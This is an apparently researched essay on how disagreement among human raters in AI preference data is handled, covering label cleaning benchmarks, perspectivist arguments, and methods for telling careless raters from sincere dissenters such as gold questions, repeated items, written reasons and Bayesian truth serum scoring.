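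Majority voting helps explain this failure, because it gives split and unanimous pairs the same label. Keeping the individual labels should help, since the reward model would then learn a reward gap of 1.39 for an 80/20 split and a much larger one for a nearly unanimous pair. But a gap of 1.39 could still reflect either strong, opposite preferences or a slight difference that some raters missed.

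Siththaranjan and colleagues try to separate these cases with a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the model outputs an average and a spread. An 80/20 split could mean that the averages differ by 0.84 with a combined spread of 1, or by 8.4 with a spread of 10. The model can't tell which is right from one pair of responses, so it has to learn from comparisons with other responses.

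Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on data from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The model's training data didn't show which instruction applied to which label. When they trained the model on only one kind of label, differences between responses accounted for 89% (helpful) or 77% (harmless) of the variation in scores. On the combined data this fell to 53%, so the method had detected the conflict between the two instructions.

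They also used the range of scores to make the reward model cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Another version of the new model, which judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, did so 13% of the time. Judging responses this way is useful for safety, but on a question of taste it would penalise any response that a few people strongly dislike. The hidden conflict in this test was large and came from the instructions, so it is unclear whether the method would detect a minority of one in five raters who hold different values.

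### The case for cleaning

The best argument for continuing to clean preference data despite these problems is that cleaned data often produce better models. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduces PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. Some methods ask a language model to check each label, others use reward models, and the rest look for signs of poor quality, such as an overly simple prompt.

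None of the 13 methods uses disagreement between raters. Several instead compare the raters' label with a model's output, so a label counts as dissenting if it differs from the one the models would have given. The most successful method removes a pair if at least four of six publicly available reward models score the rejected response above the chosen one.

Yeh and Li trained the language model Llama3-8B on each dataset before and after cleaning. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but is designed to reach the same optimum as the formula above. To compare the resulting models, they had GPT-4o judge 200 pairs of responses and scored the responses with a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning.

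| Dataset | Cleaned model wins or ties | Average score before cleaning | Average score after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 70.5% | 6.00 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 4.11 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 77.0% | 6.32 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 75.0% | 6.51 | 6.83 |

The six-model vote also worked well with most other training algorithms and base models that Yeh and Li tried. Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had marked as unreliable and found that many had unusable prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. Removing these pairs doesn't suppress anyone's views, and a developer who kept every label to preserve dissent would also keep many worthless ones.

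The measures are less solid. A tie counts in favour of the cleaned model, so a method that changes nothing would score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored at least 58%, although the average reward fell for ten of them. Neither kind of measure is fully independent of the cleaning. A model trained on pairs that six reward models rate highly will probably score well on a seventh. GPT-4o served as both a cleaning method and a judge, but its method didn't rank first, so this overlap can't explain the results.

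Neither measure could detect the loss of a minority view. Suppose a model gives the minority's answer to 20% of contested prompts before cleaning and to none afterward, and that identical answers tie. If the judge shares the majority's taste, the cleaned model ties on 80% of the prompts and wins on the rest, so it scores 100%. It also scores 100% if the judge has no preference between the two answers. If the judge sides entirely with the minority, it still scores 80%, which is higher than any figure in the table.

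If the scoring model rates the minority's answer 1.39 points lower, removing that answer from a fifth of the responses would raise the average score by 0.28. Cleaning raised the average by 0.33 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.14 on UltraFeedback. Those gains may have other causes, but the benchmark can't rule out that they come from losing minority answers.

Two features of the set-up make a loss even harder to find. The HelpSteer2 labels had already passed through NVIDIA's filters, which had removed most pairs on which raters took opposite sides. Yeh and Li also trained with β = 0.1, which reduces a 20% preference towards one answer in a million even without cleaning.

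Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels they can't say how many good labels each method removes, and that automated cleaning may "remove minority viewpoints". To measure the effect on minority viewpoints, a researcher could collect prompts on which attentive raters are known to disagree, and compare how often models trained on the labels before and after cleaning give each answer. Both models would need a larger β, or the minority's answer might be too rare to count in either.

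## When disagreement should count as information

Whether it matters that cleaning removes minority views depends on whether those views were worth keeping. Perspectivism is the position that some labelling tasks have several valid answers, which data and models should keep. The argument has three steps:

1. Some labelling tasks have no single correct answer.
2. On these tasks, attentive raters disagree in patterned ways, so their differences aren't just random error.
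3. Merging their labels therefore decides whose view counts, although the result looks like a measurement.

Evidence can support or undermine the first two steps, and the third follows from them. None of the three determines what a model should do with the views a developer keeps, and most of the objections are about that.

### Tasks with more than one right answer

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people which relation a medical sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents to a rare disease in patients with kidney failure. Some raters chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". Under the task's definitions, a cause always produces its effect, while a side effect only might occur. Most experts could not tell from the sentence which one applied, so Aroyo and Welty conclude that the sentence has no single true interpretation.

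The amount of disagreement also showed how clearly a sentence expressed a fact. All the raters agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, but they split over one about using the insecticide DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. A reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it is a much worse example of how people express that fact. A majority label would make the two sentences look equally clear.

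Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely related to consensus. Perspectivists would do better without this claim, because if truth were consensus, a rater who disagreed with everyone would be wrong by definition. Aroyo and Welty's own scoring method labels raters as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally agree with no other rater.

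The claim that disagreement is information is easier to defend if it excludes errors. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation. She accepts that a single truth makes sense for a question like whether an image contains a bird. But if someone asks a friend whether everything is OK and the friend replies that they're just mad at their agent, one rater could reasonably record a yes and another a no. *Whose Values?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to labelling the values expressed in social media posts. Plank concedes that researchers still lack a theory of what separates an error from a hard case.

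Disagreement with the majority does not by itself show that a task has several right answers. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue that majority labels can represent almost none of the people who produced them. In one of their examples, 13 experts diagnosed 427 medical images, and no expert matched the majority on more than 89%. Ordinary mistakes could produce the same result. If each expert were independently right 85% of the time, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time, so each expert would match it on about 85% of images.

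### Patterns in the disagreement

Raters disagree more on some subjects than on others, which carelessness alone would not explain. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which people in eight countries differed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. Other studies found that non-Black raters were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic.

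A merged label hides these patterns, and developers can then mistake a rater's distance from the average for prejudice. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, trace this mistake to two meanings of "bias". If developers treat the average label as the truth, a rater far from it is biased in the statistical sense. But that rater may belong to the group a post insults and understand the insult better than the other raters, in which case the average may be the prejudiced answer. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, also criticise the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise.

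The majority label for the lynching conversation in DICES-350 would depend on how many Black raters the developer chose to recruit, but it would look like a measurement of the conversation itself.

Keeping every label doesn't remove this choice, because someone still has to select the raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's beliefs about each item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. One dataset they describe has labels from 641 people but covers only 15 posts.

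Also, not all perspectivists oppose merging labels. Cabitza and colleagues call an approach weak perspectivism if it collects many views and then combines them, and strong perspectivism if it keeps them separate through training or testing. A developer who merges labels can answer much of the third step by explaining whose views the result represents, but not by calling it the "ground truth".

### Applying a rule or reporting a view

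Röttger and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance whether they want disagreement. Raters apply the developer's written rule in a prescriptive task and report their own views in a descriptive one.

The MultiPref prompt about physically disciplining a pet shows the difference. One response lists methods, and the other rejects the idea. Suppose the list includes smacking, and nine raters choose the rejection while one chooses the list.

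A prescriptive instruction might be: "Whatever your own opinion, choose the response that follows our policy. Responses must not recommend causing an animal pain." Under this instruction, the tenth rater has made an error, because smacking causes pain. It would still be an error if nine raters had chosen the list. The developer should correct the label and find out whether the rater overlooked the policy or found it unclear.

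A descriptive instruction might read, "Which response would you personally prefer? Ignore what you think other people would choose." Under this instruction, the same rater's choice of the list shows that one person in ten on this panel prefers it. The rater could still have clicked the wrong button, but the developer can't detect that from the policy or the other nine labels. If the developer changed the label to match the majority, the data would misreport the rater's preference.

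If the instruction is only "Which response is better?", a dissenting label could be either a failed attempt to apply the developer's standard or an honest preference. Röttger and colleagues call it an "undesirable middle ground" when instructions neither set a clear standard nor clearly ask for raters' own views. They reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and judged only five to be very closely aligned with either approach.

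They also tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20, and each group judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Report your own feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
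| Apply detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The second and third groups both had to decide whether posts met the criteria for hate speech, so the detailed guidelines probably explain most of the difference between them. However, only the second group was also told to disregard personal feelings. The researchers chose posts on which earlier raters had split, so the low figures don't show how often people disagree about ordinary posts.

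The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from mistakes. Pairs of raters given detailed criteria disagreed 6.3% of the time, while pairs who reported their own feelings disagreed 26.1% of the time. Because raters were assigned to the groups at random, both groups probably contained similar numbers of careless people. If mistakes were equally common in both groups, they would explain at most about a quarter of the disagreement over personal feelings. The true share could be higher if the detailed criteria also made people read more carefully.

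High agreement among raters doesn't prove that their guidelines are good. Aroyo and Welty describe guidelines that told raters to treat geographic relations as static. A sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital therefore counted as evidence that she was located there, and a rater who understood the sentence correctly would have been marked wrong.

### Degrees of subjectivity

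Developers still have to decide which tasks suit which kind of instruction. Kraus and Kroll use a scale with three levels:

- Manifest content is directly observable, such as how often the name "Susan" appears in a document. Disagreement here is probably a mistake.
- Latent pattern content can be defined well in guidelines but still leaves room for reasonable disagreement, as when an image is ambiguous.
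- Latent projective content requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience, as when they decide whether language is sexist.

A single preference label can involve judging which response is shorter (manifest content), whether a response amounts to a refusal (a latent pattern), and which response is better (usually projective).

A subjective task can still contain easy items. Kraus and Kroll imagine a task in which raters separate factual statements about religion from evaluative ones. They expect raters to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a claim about which religions are most peaceful is evaluative, but to disagree about an expression of pity that ends with "Bless them!"

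Kraus and Kroll warn against trying to define subjective concepts exhaustively, whereas prescriptive tasks depend on detailed definitions. The two approaches suit different purposes. A study of what viewers consider violent fails if its definition of violence differs from theirs, but a company that enforces its own policy on violent content can use a definition that many of its users reject. Developers therefore need to say what the labels are for, because the subject of a task doesn't by itself determine whether an unusual label is an error.

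### Views that developers may want to exclude

Some preferences are cruel or rest on false beliefs, and a developer may not want a model to learn them even if people hold them sincerely. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue this in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They agree with perspectivists that standard RLHF averages away disagreement and that the average favours some people's values over others', but they think that representing everyone's values more faithfully would make matters worse.

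They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults consider physical punishment necessary for raising a child. They also cite surveys in which majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. A model that faithfully reproduced local opinion would have to accommodate these views.

Kazeev and Phan instead propose a floor that no preference can override. They think a model should aim for competence while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Above that floor, they welcome differences in language, in custom and in how people weigh real trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism or economic growth against conservation.

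Perspectivists can accept this argument where it concerns facts. A rater who prefers a response because it denies that vaccines are safe has revealed a preference, but whether vaccines are safe still has a correct answer. A developer can record the preference without training a model to repeat the claim.

The argument about cruelty is harder to answer, but it doesn't support filtering by agreement. Agreement filters remove rare views, and many of the views that Kazeev and Phan want to exclude are common. On a panel where most raters rejected homosexuality, an agreement filter would remove the tolerant raters first. A developer who wants to exclude a view needs to write an explicit rule against it, which others can read and dispute.

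Fleisig and colleagues ask perspectivists for the same openness, observing that perspectivist research often doesn't state the limits of acceptable disagreement. Raters might reasonably label a painting of a bird "bird" or "painting", but not "cat". The limits are much harder to set for toxicity, and a researcher who doesn't set them may let the majority do so by default. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that developers state any limits before labelling begins.

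Kazeev and Phan's floor doesn't fully explain which views they exclude. They argue that each part of the floor can be tested externally, for example by checking whether a claim is true or whether advice works, but that values such as gender roles can't be tested this way and can only be aggregated. Yet they count misogyny among the views that violate the floor. A test of accuracy would rule out false claims about women, but not a sincere preference that women should stay at home. Excluding that preference requires a further principle, such as equality, which the floor doesn't include.

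Perspectivists also have not solved the problem that raters often reward responses that agree with them or sound confident, even when a correction would help them more. Both majority and dissenting raters can do this, so keeping every label preserves people's reactions in the moment, which may differ from their considered values. Some labels may express no stable preference. Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by its results where possible, but this helps little when two people simply want answers of different lengths.

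### When a system needs one rule

A content filter must either block a post or leave it up, so a developer can't always act on several views at once. This is a good reason to merge labels when making the decision, but not to discard the individual labels beforehand. A developer who has recorded a six-to-four split can still take the majority answer, require a larger majority, or give more weight to the people the decision affects. If the dataset contains only the majority label, the developer can only take the majority answer.

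Merging labels later has limits, because people answer differently when they think about the consequences. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters saw the same material but were asked either a factual question or whether a rule had been broken. For example, they judged either whether clothing matched a description or whether it violated a dress code with the same wording. Raters were less likely to say that someone had broken the rule than that the relevant features were present. A developer therefore can't assume that labels collected as descriptions will work later as judgments about punishment.

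A language model can sometimes satisfy both raters in a disagreement. If one prefers a response because it is concise and the other prefers a different response because it doesn't discriminate, a new response could be both. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for such responses instead of assuming that one rater's preference must be rejected. This wouldn't work for the pet prompt if one rater wanted a list that included smacking and the other objected to any list that did.

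Personalisation doesn't settle the matter either. A model could give each user the answer they prefer, but Fleisig and colleagues point out that this could reinforce misinformation the user already believes. The developer would still have to decide which preferences a model should follow.

### Weak predictions from demographics

Fleisig and colleagues cite several studies in which a rater's age or gender did not predict their labels, though one might expect it to if disagreement is patterned. One found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, considered separately, did not effectively predict disagreement about hate speech. Another found no significant gender differences across several tasks. In a third, race was an important predictor, but gender and education were not.

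These results weaken the case for treating each demographic group as if it had a single view. They weaken perspectivism less, because disagreement can follow other patterns. In the study where race mattered, people's social media use and opinions about online toxicity also helped to predict their labels. In another case, Venezuelan raters made apparent errors in labelling images because some Spanish words cover slightly different sets of objects from their English translations. Data on the raters' ages and genders would not have revealed this cause.

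Average results can also hide large differences on particular items, such as the gap between Black and White raters on whether the lynching conversation was unsafe. Even there, a developer who assumed that every Black rater would call it unsafe would be wrong about 30% of them. This is a reason to keep individual labels instead of inferring people's opinions from their demographic group.

Demographics predict ratings only weakly, which makes recruitment harder. A developer can recruit equal numbers of men and women, but may not know which experiences or beliefs will divide raters on a new task. Fleisig and colleagues recommend asking raters about factors likely to matter for the task.

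### Careless labels

Kraus and Kroll object to the most extreme form of perspectivism, which holds that no answer on a subjective task is more valid than another and so keeps every label. Some raters misread the question or don't read it at all, and their labels don't represent anyone's view.

Suppose that 20% of attentive raters hold a minority view on a two-way question, and that 15% of all raters click at random. The minority answer then gets 24.5% of the labels. A view held by 2% of attentive raters would get 9.2%, and one held by none of them would still get 7.5%. If the careless raters always chose the majority answer instead, the 20% minority's share would fall to 17%. Random clicking obscures small minorities the most, because a developer can't easily tell a rare view from an answer that nobody meant to give.

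Perspectivists acknowledge that subjectivity is hard to separate from error. Cabitza and colleagues list this as an open research question and ask when the two can be separated at all. Fleisig and colleagues predict that perspectivist methods will see limited use unless researchers find ways to maintain quality without discarding disagreement. Agreement coefficients can't check quality in a descriptive task because, as Röttger and colleagues explain, they can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the raters have done it.

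## Telling careless raters from dissenting ones

A dissenting rater can usually explain a choice, would make it again a week later, and gets the easy questions right. Someone who clicks without reading tends to fail at least one of these tests. A developer can run all three without checking whether the rater agrees with others on contested items.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out what such tests have to separate. They write the label that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

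$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error from a difficult item, $\rho_i$ is the rater's lasting tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary slip, perhaps from tiredness. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues let the true label differ between raters. If each rater labels each item only once, the developer needs further evidence about the same rater to tell whether an unusual label is a slip or the rater's settled answer.

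### Easy questions and response times

Gold questions are unfair to dissenters when the fixed answer is an opinion, but some questions have an answer that doesn't depend on the rater's values. For these, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using responses that are obviously wrong, off-topic or exceptionally good. They found natural examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In a few conversations, the chatbot had just repeated the user's message. One rater gave such a response a 1 on one occasion and a 47 on another, and probably hadn't read the one scored 47.

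Suppose a developer mixes ten clear questions of this kind into the work and allows two mistakes. A rater who tosses a coin passes about 5% of the time, and an attentive rater who gets one question in twenty wrong passes 99% of the time. The test also separates two kinds of rater who both scored 0.4 under MACE. The dissenters in the ten-rater example would nearly always pass, while a rater who shares the majority's view but clicks at random 60% of the time would fail about 62% of the time.

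The right answer should be on the left as often as on the right, or a rater who always clicks the same side could pass. Even then, the test misses raters who read easy items carefully but skim hard ones. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistent answers persisted among raters who had passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items.

A spam rater might also learn to spot easy questions in a set made up mostly of borderline ones. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They wanted borderline cases, so they aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels and only 2% from the two extremes. To use easy questions as checks with a set like this, a developer would have to add them.

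Response times are easy to collect. The necklace pair from MultiPref contains about 400 words, so someone who reads 250 words a minute needs over a minute and a half to read both responses. A rater who answers in five seconds hasn't read them, but may still have a real preference if they dislike long answers and could see at a glance which one was long. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend flagging unusually fast work for review, and suggest that pay should not penalise careful deliberation. Timing checks also miss raters who open a task, do something else for two minutes and then click.

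### Written reasons

Explaining a label is harder than choosing one at random. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this difference in difficulty to separate errors from real differences of interpretation. In their task, natural language inference, raters read a passage and decide whether it makes a second statement true, false or neither.

In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four raters labelled 500 items and wrote one sentence to justify each label. They could choose more than one label per item. At least a month later, the same raters read all 1,933 explanations, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who chose it still accepted their own explanation.

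In one item, the passage said a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement was that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neither" because the passage gives no maximum price. One chose "false" because the passage talks about cents, not dollars. The fourth chose "true", but their explanation only restated the price. On the second reading, all four rejected the explanation for "true", including the rater who wrote it. The rater who had chosen "false" also rejected their own explanation, so "false" counts as an error here, even though two of the other three raters accepted the explanation. An agreement filter might also have dropped "false" because only one rater chose it, but it would have been just as likely to do so if that rater had stood by the label.

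Authors stood by 89% of their explanations. By this standard, 129 of the 878 different labels on the 500 items were errors, or about 15%. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so much of the disagreement came from people who still accepted their own reasons a month later. (The items came from a collection chosen for low agreement, so ordinary data would contain less disagreement to begin with.)

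Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried keeping an explanation only if most of the other raters accepted it. That raised alpha to 0.69, but removing labels that most people reject is likely to raise agreement anyway. The rule also removed 92 explanations for "neither" that the raters who wrote them still accepted.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the dataset's labels by how few of the four raters had chosen them, and 42 of the top 100 were errors. That is about three times the error rate among all labels, but the raters who had given the other 58 still accepted them. GPT-4, which read the explanations, did slightly better, with 46 errors in its top 100. Newer models might do better still, but deleting every label on either list would have removed more valid labels than errors.

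Asking for reasons also has weaknesses. In the second round, raters saw everyone's explanations, so a dissenter who gave in to the others would have a sincere label counted as an error. A rater who approves all of their own explanations without reading them makes no errors by this definition. A spam rater can also have a chatbot write the explanations. The method also takes a lot of time. Each of the four raters spent about 41 hours on 500 items, for a total of about 20 minutes per item.

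For preference labels, a simpler version would be to check whether the rater's reason fits the choice, which a reviewer can do without sharing the rater's taste. For example, "too long" is a sensible reason for rejecting the 356-word necklace answer, but a rater who gave that reason and rejected the 53-word answer probably clicked the wrong button.

### Asking the same question twice

Repeating items measures self-consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when asked the same or an equivalent question again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

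The table applies this check to four kinds of rater, using the items from the ten-rater example (70 clear ones and 30 contested ones).

| Rater | Matches the majority | Clear gold questions right | Same answer to repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Attentive, but has no opinion on contested items | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Shares the majority view, clicks at random 60% of the time | 70% | 70% | 58% |
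| Always clicks "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A rater who has no opinion on contested items and guesses will match the majority more often than a dissenter does, so an agreement filter would remove the dissenter first. A filter that repeats items and checks whether raters give the same answer again would remove the guesser first. It works best if the developer repeats contested items, where the guesser gives the same answer only half the time. A random selection would consist mostly of clear items, on which the two raters behave identically.

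The last row shows why repeating questions isn't enough by itself. A rater who always clicks the same button gives the same answer every time, and only the gold questions catch them.

Repeating a question also can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes every time. Chew and colleagues give the example of a rater without medical knowledge who is asked twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. It can, but the rater answers "false" both times, and so looks as reliable as an expert.

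### When there is no preference to measure

Raters can answer inconsistently without being careless. Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a scale according to how much they reveal about the rater's values. A genuine preference is fairly stable over time and stays the same when the question is reworded. The rater forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it carries some information but may change with the context. A non-attitude is an answer given only because the task requires one, with no preference behind it. The researchers also allow for measurement artefacts, where the rater has misread the task.

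Each kind of answer calls for a different response. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and would ask better questions where raters are constructing their preferences. They reserve pluralistic methods, which preserve differences between people, for genuine preferences, since preserving non-attitudes would only preserve noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for examples of people who had scored identical responses from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. One rater gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the second case as a constructed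 preference because the answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

These proportions are poor estimates of how common each kind is. Ghafouri and colleagues examined only inconsistent answers and classified them largely by subject. They reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But the person who scored "Hello" three different ways may have had no opinion or may not have been paying attention. The scores would look the same either way, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what the raters were thinking.

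### What a self-consistency filter did to PluriHarms

PluriHarms has no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a prompt about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Their average scores were 80 and 65, so raters as a group seem to have noticed a difference that the researchers considered superficial.

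Their main measure is an inconsistency ratio. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across all subjects. Raters with below-median ratios gave prompts harm scores that averaged 13 points out of 100 higher than those from the other half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

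Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix supports a smaller figure. The majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew panels of five only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine the two comparisons, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

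Some verdicts would also change if a developer removed raters at random. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random half of the 100 would give the opposite majority verdict about a quarter of the time. PluriHarms contains many such borderline prompts by design. A comparison with random removal would show how much of the 11% is related to consistency.

The 13-point gap is a more serious reason to doubt that self-consistency is a neutral filter, because removing the inconsistent raters makes the remaining data stricter about harm. If the consistent raters read more carefully, their stricter scores might be better. But if many of the inconsistent raters were sincerely lenient, the filter would remove one side of a dispute, even though it doesn't measure whether raters agree with each other.

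The link between consistency and strictness may also be partly mechanical. On a simple measure of variation, a rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. The ratio avoids this result, since that rater's ratio is zero divided by zero, but it can still favour strict raters. Suppose 100 of the 150 prompts belong to harm themes and the other 50 are too innocent to belong to any. One rater gives 100 to every prompt in a theme and 0 to the rest. A second gives 100 only to the worst quarter of the prompts in each theme and 0 to everything else. Both follow a clear rule and would give the same scores again next week.

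The strict rater's scores never vary within a theme, so their ratio is 0. The lenient rater's ratio is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{5}{6}} = 1.35$$

which looks worse than random. The ratio penalises the second rater for distinguishing between mild and serious requests on the same subject. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at different levels of harm, so raters had good reason to make such distinctions. It is unclear how much of the −0.65 comes from this effect, and real repeated items would be the best way to find out.

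Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether personal traits predict inconsistency. Among 97 raters, none of the traits they tried, including age, race, politics, education and psychological measures, had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests a self-consistency filter wouldn't disproportionately remove one demographic group. It also means checking the demographics of the removed raters could miss the problem, because the panel could lose most of its lenient members while keeping the same mix of ages and races. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in the harm scores themselves, or 7% when they included combinations of traits.

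A developer can check for this kind of loss by comparing the average score before and after filtering. If the average changes, a fairer rule would compare each rater's consistency only with that of similarly strict raters.

### Asking raters to predict other people's answers

Payment schemes based on agreement encourage dissenters to hide their views. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scoring method that removes this incentive. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will choose each option. An answer then scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

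$$\text{score for an answer} = \ln\frac{\text{share who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average here is a geometric mean, which suits ratios better than the ordinary one.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer the long necklace answer and 20% prefer the short one. People often think their own view is more common than others think it is, so suppose the majority raters predict that 10% of raters will prefer the short answer, and the minority raters predict 25%.

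| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share who chose it | 80% | 20% |
| Average predicted share | 87% | 12% |
| Score | −0.08 | +0.51 |

The minority's answer scores better, although four out of five raters disagree with it. This doesn't tempt majority raters to switch, because they don't know the results in advance. A majority rater who expects only 10% to choose the short answer expects it to score −0.09, against +0.02 for the long one. A minority rater, who expects 25% to choose it, expects +0.69 for the short answer and −0.14 for the long one. Each therefore expects to score best by answering honestly. Prelec shows that this holds even for people who believe they are in a minority.

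The scores are less useful for finding spam on a single item. Someone who tossed a coin between the two answers would average +0.21, which is more than an honest majority rater scores. The full method adds a second score for accurate predictions. If the coin-tosser predicts an even split, the second score only halves their lead. The coin-tosser benefits in this example because the minority turned out larger than most people expected. Over many items, honest raters should come out ahead, provided that the method's assumptions hold.

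Those assumptions are hard to meet. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on a related scheme, gives the example of asking people whether they prefer red or white wine. To guarantee honest answers, the theory assumes that each person's taste is an independent random draw from a distribution everyone knows. Raters who judge unfamiliar chatbot responses rarely know how tastes are distributed. Prelec's original version also relies on a very large number of respondents, though later researchers have adapted it to small groups.

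Experiments give some support to the idea. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. The researchers could check who was lying because they knew which items were invented, but there is no such check on whether a rater truly prefers a short answer.

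Prelec's team later used predictions to find correct answers as well as honest ones, a method Scientific American's *Hive Mind* calls "surprisingly popular". It is a poor way to merge preference labels. On the necklace question, it would pick the short answer, which 80% of raters rejected. Picking a minority answer makes sense when a few people know a fact that the rest have missed, but not when people just have different tastes.

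### One correct answer per group

These methods all score raters one at a time, so they don't use the fact that the two dissenters in the ten-rater example always agree with each other. NUTMEG, by Ivey and colleagues, can use this agreement because it allows a separate correct answer for each group of raters.

The developer first assigns every rater to a group. The method then works much like MACE, except that a rater who tries gives the correct answer for their own group. If the developer puts the two dissenters in a group of their own, each matches the group's answer every time, and their estimated competence rises from 0.4 to nearly 1. The eight majority raters also score nearly 1.

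In this model, each rater belongs to only one group, and the program does not use one group's answers to estimate another's reliability. Fitting the model is therefore close to running MACE separately on each group, which is why it protects the dissenters and why it needs so much data.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The data had 500 items with two possible answers and five labels each. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of spam from none to 25%. NUTMEG's estimates of the raters' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's answers, whereas MACE and majority voting missed more of them as the groups disagreed on more items.

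The test suits NUTMEG because the artificial raters behave exactly as its model assumes, always giving their group's answer unless they are spamming. Even so, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between groups when there was very little. On a mostly factual task, it could therefore treat some careless labels as a minority view.

A second experiment measured how many labels NUTMEG needs, with 10% spam and groups that disagreed on a fifth of the items. With five labels per item, it recovered 92% of the answers of a group that made up 30% of the raters. A group that made up 10% would need more than 15 labels per item to match that. Copying the majority's answers would already match a minority group's on 80% of items.

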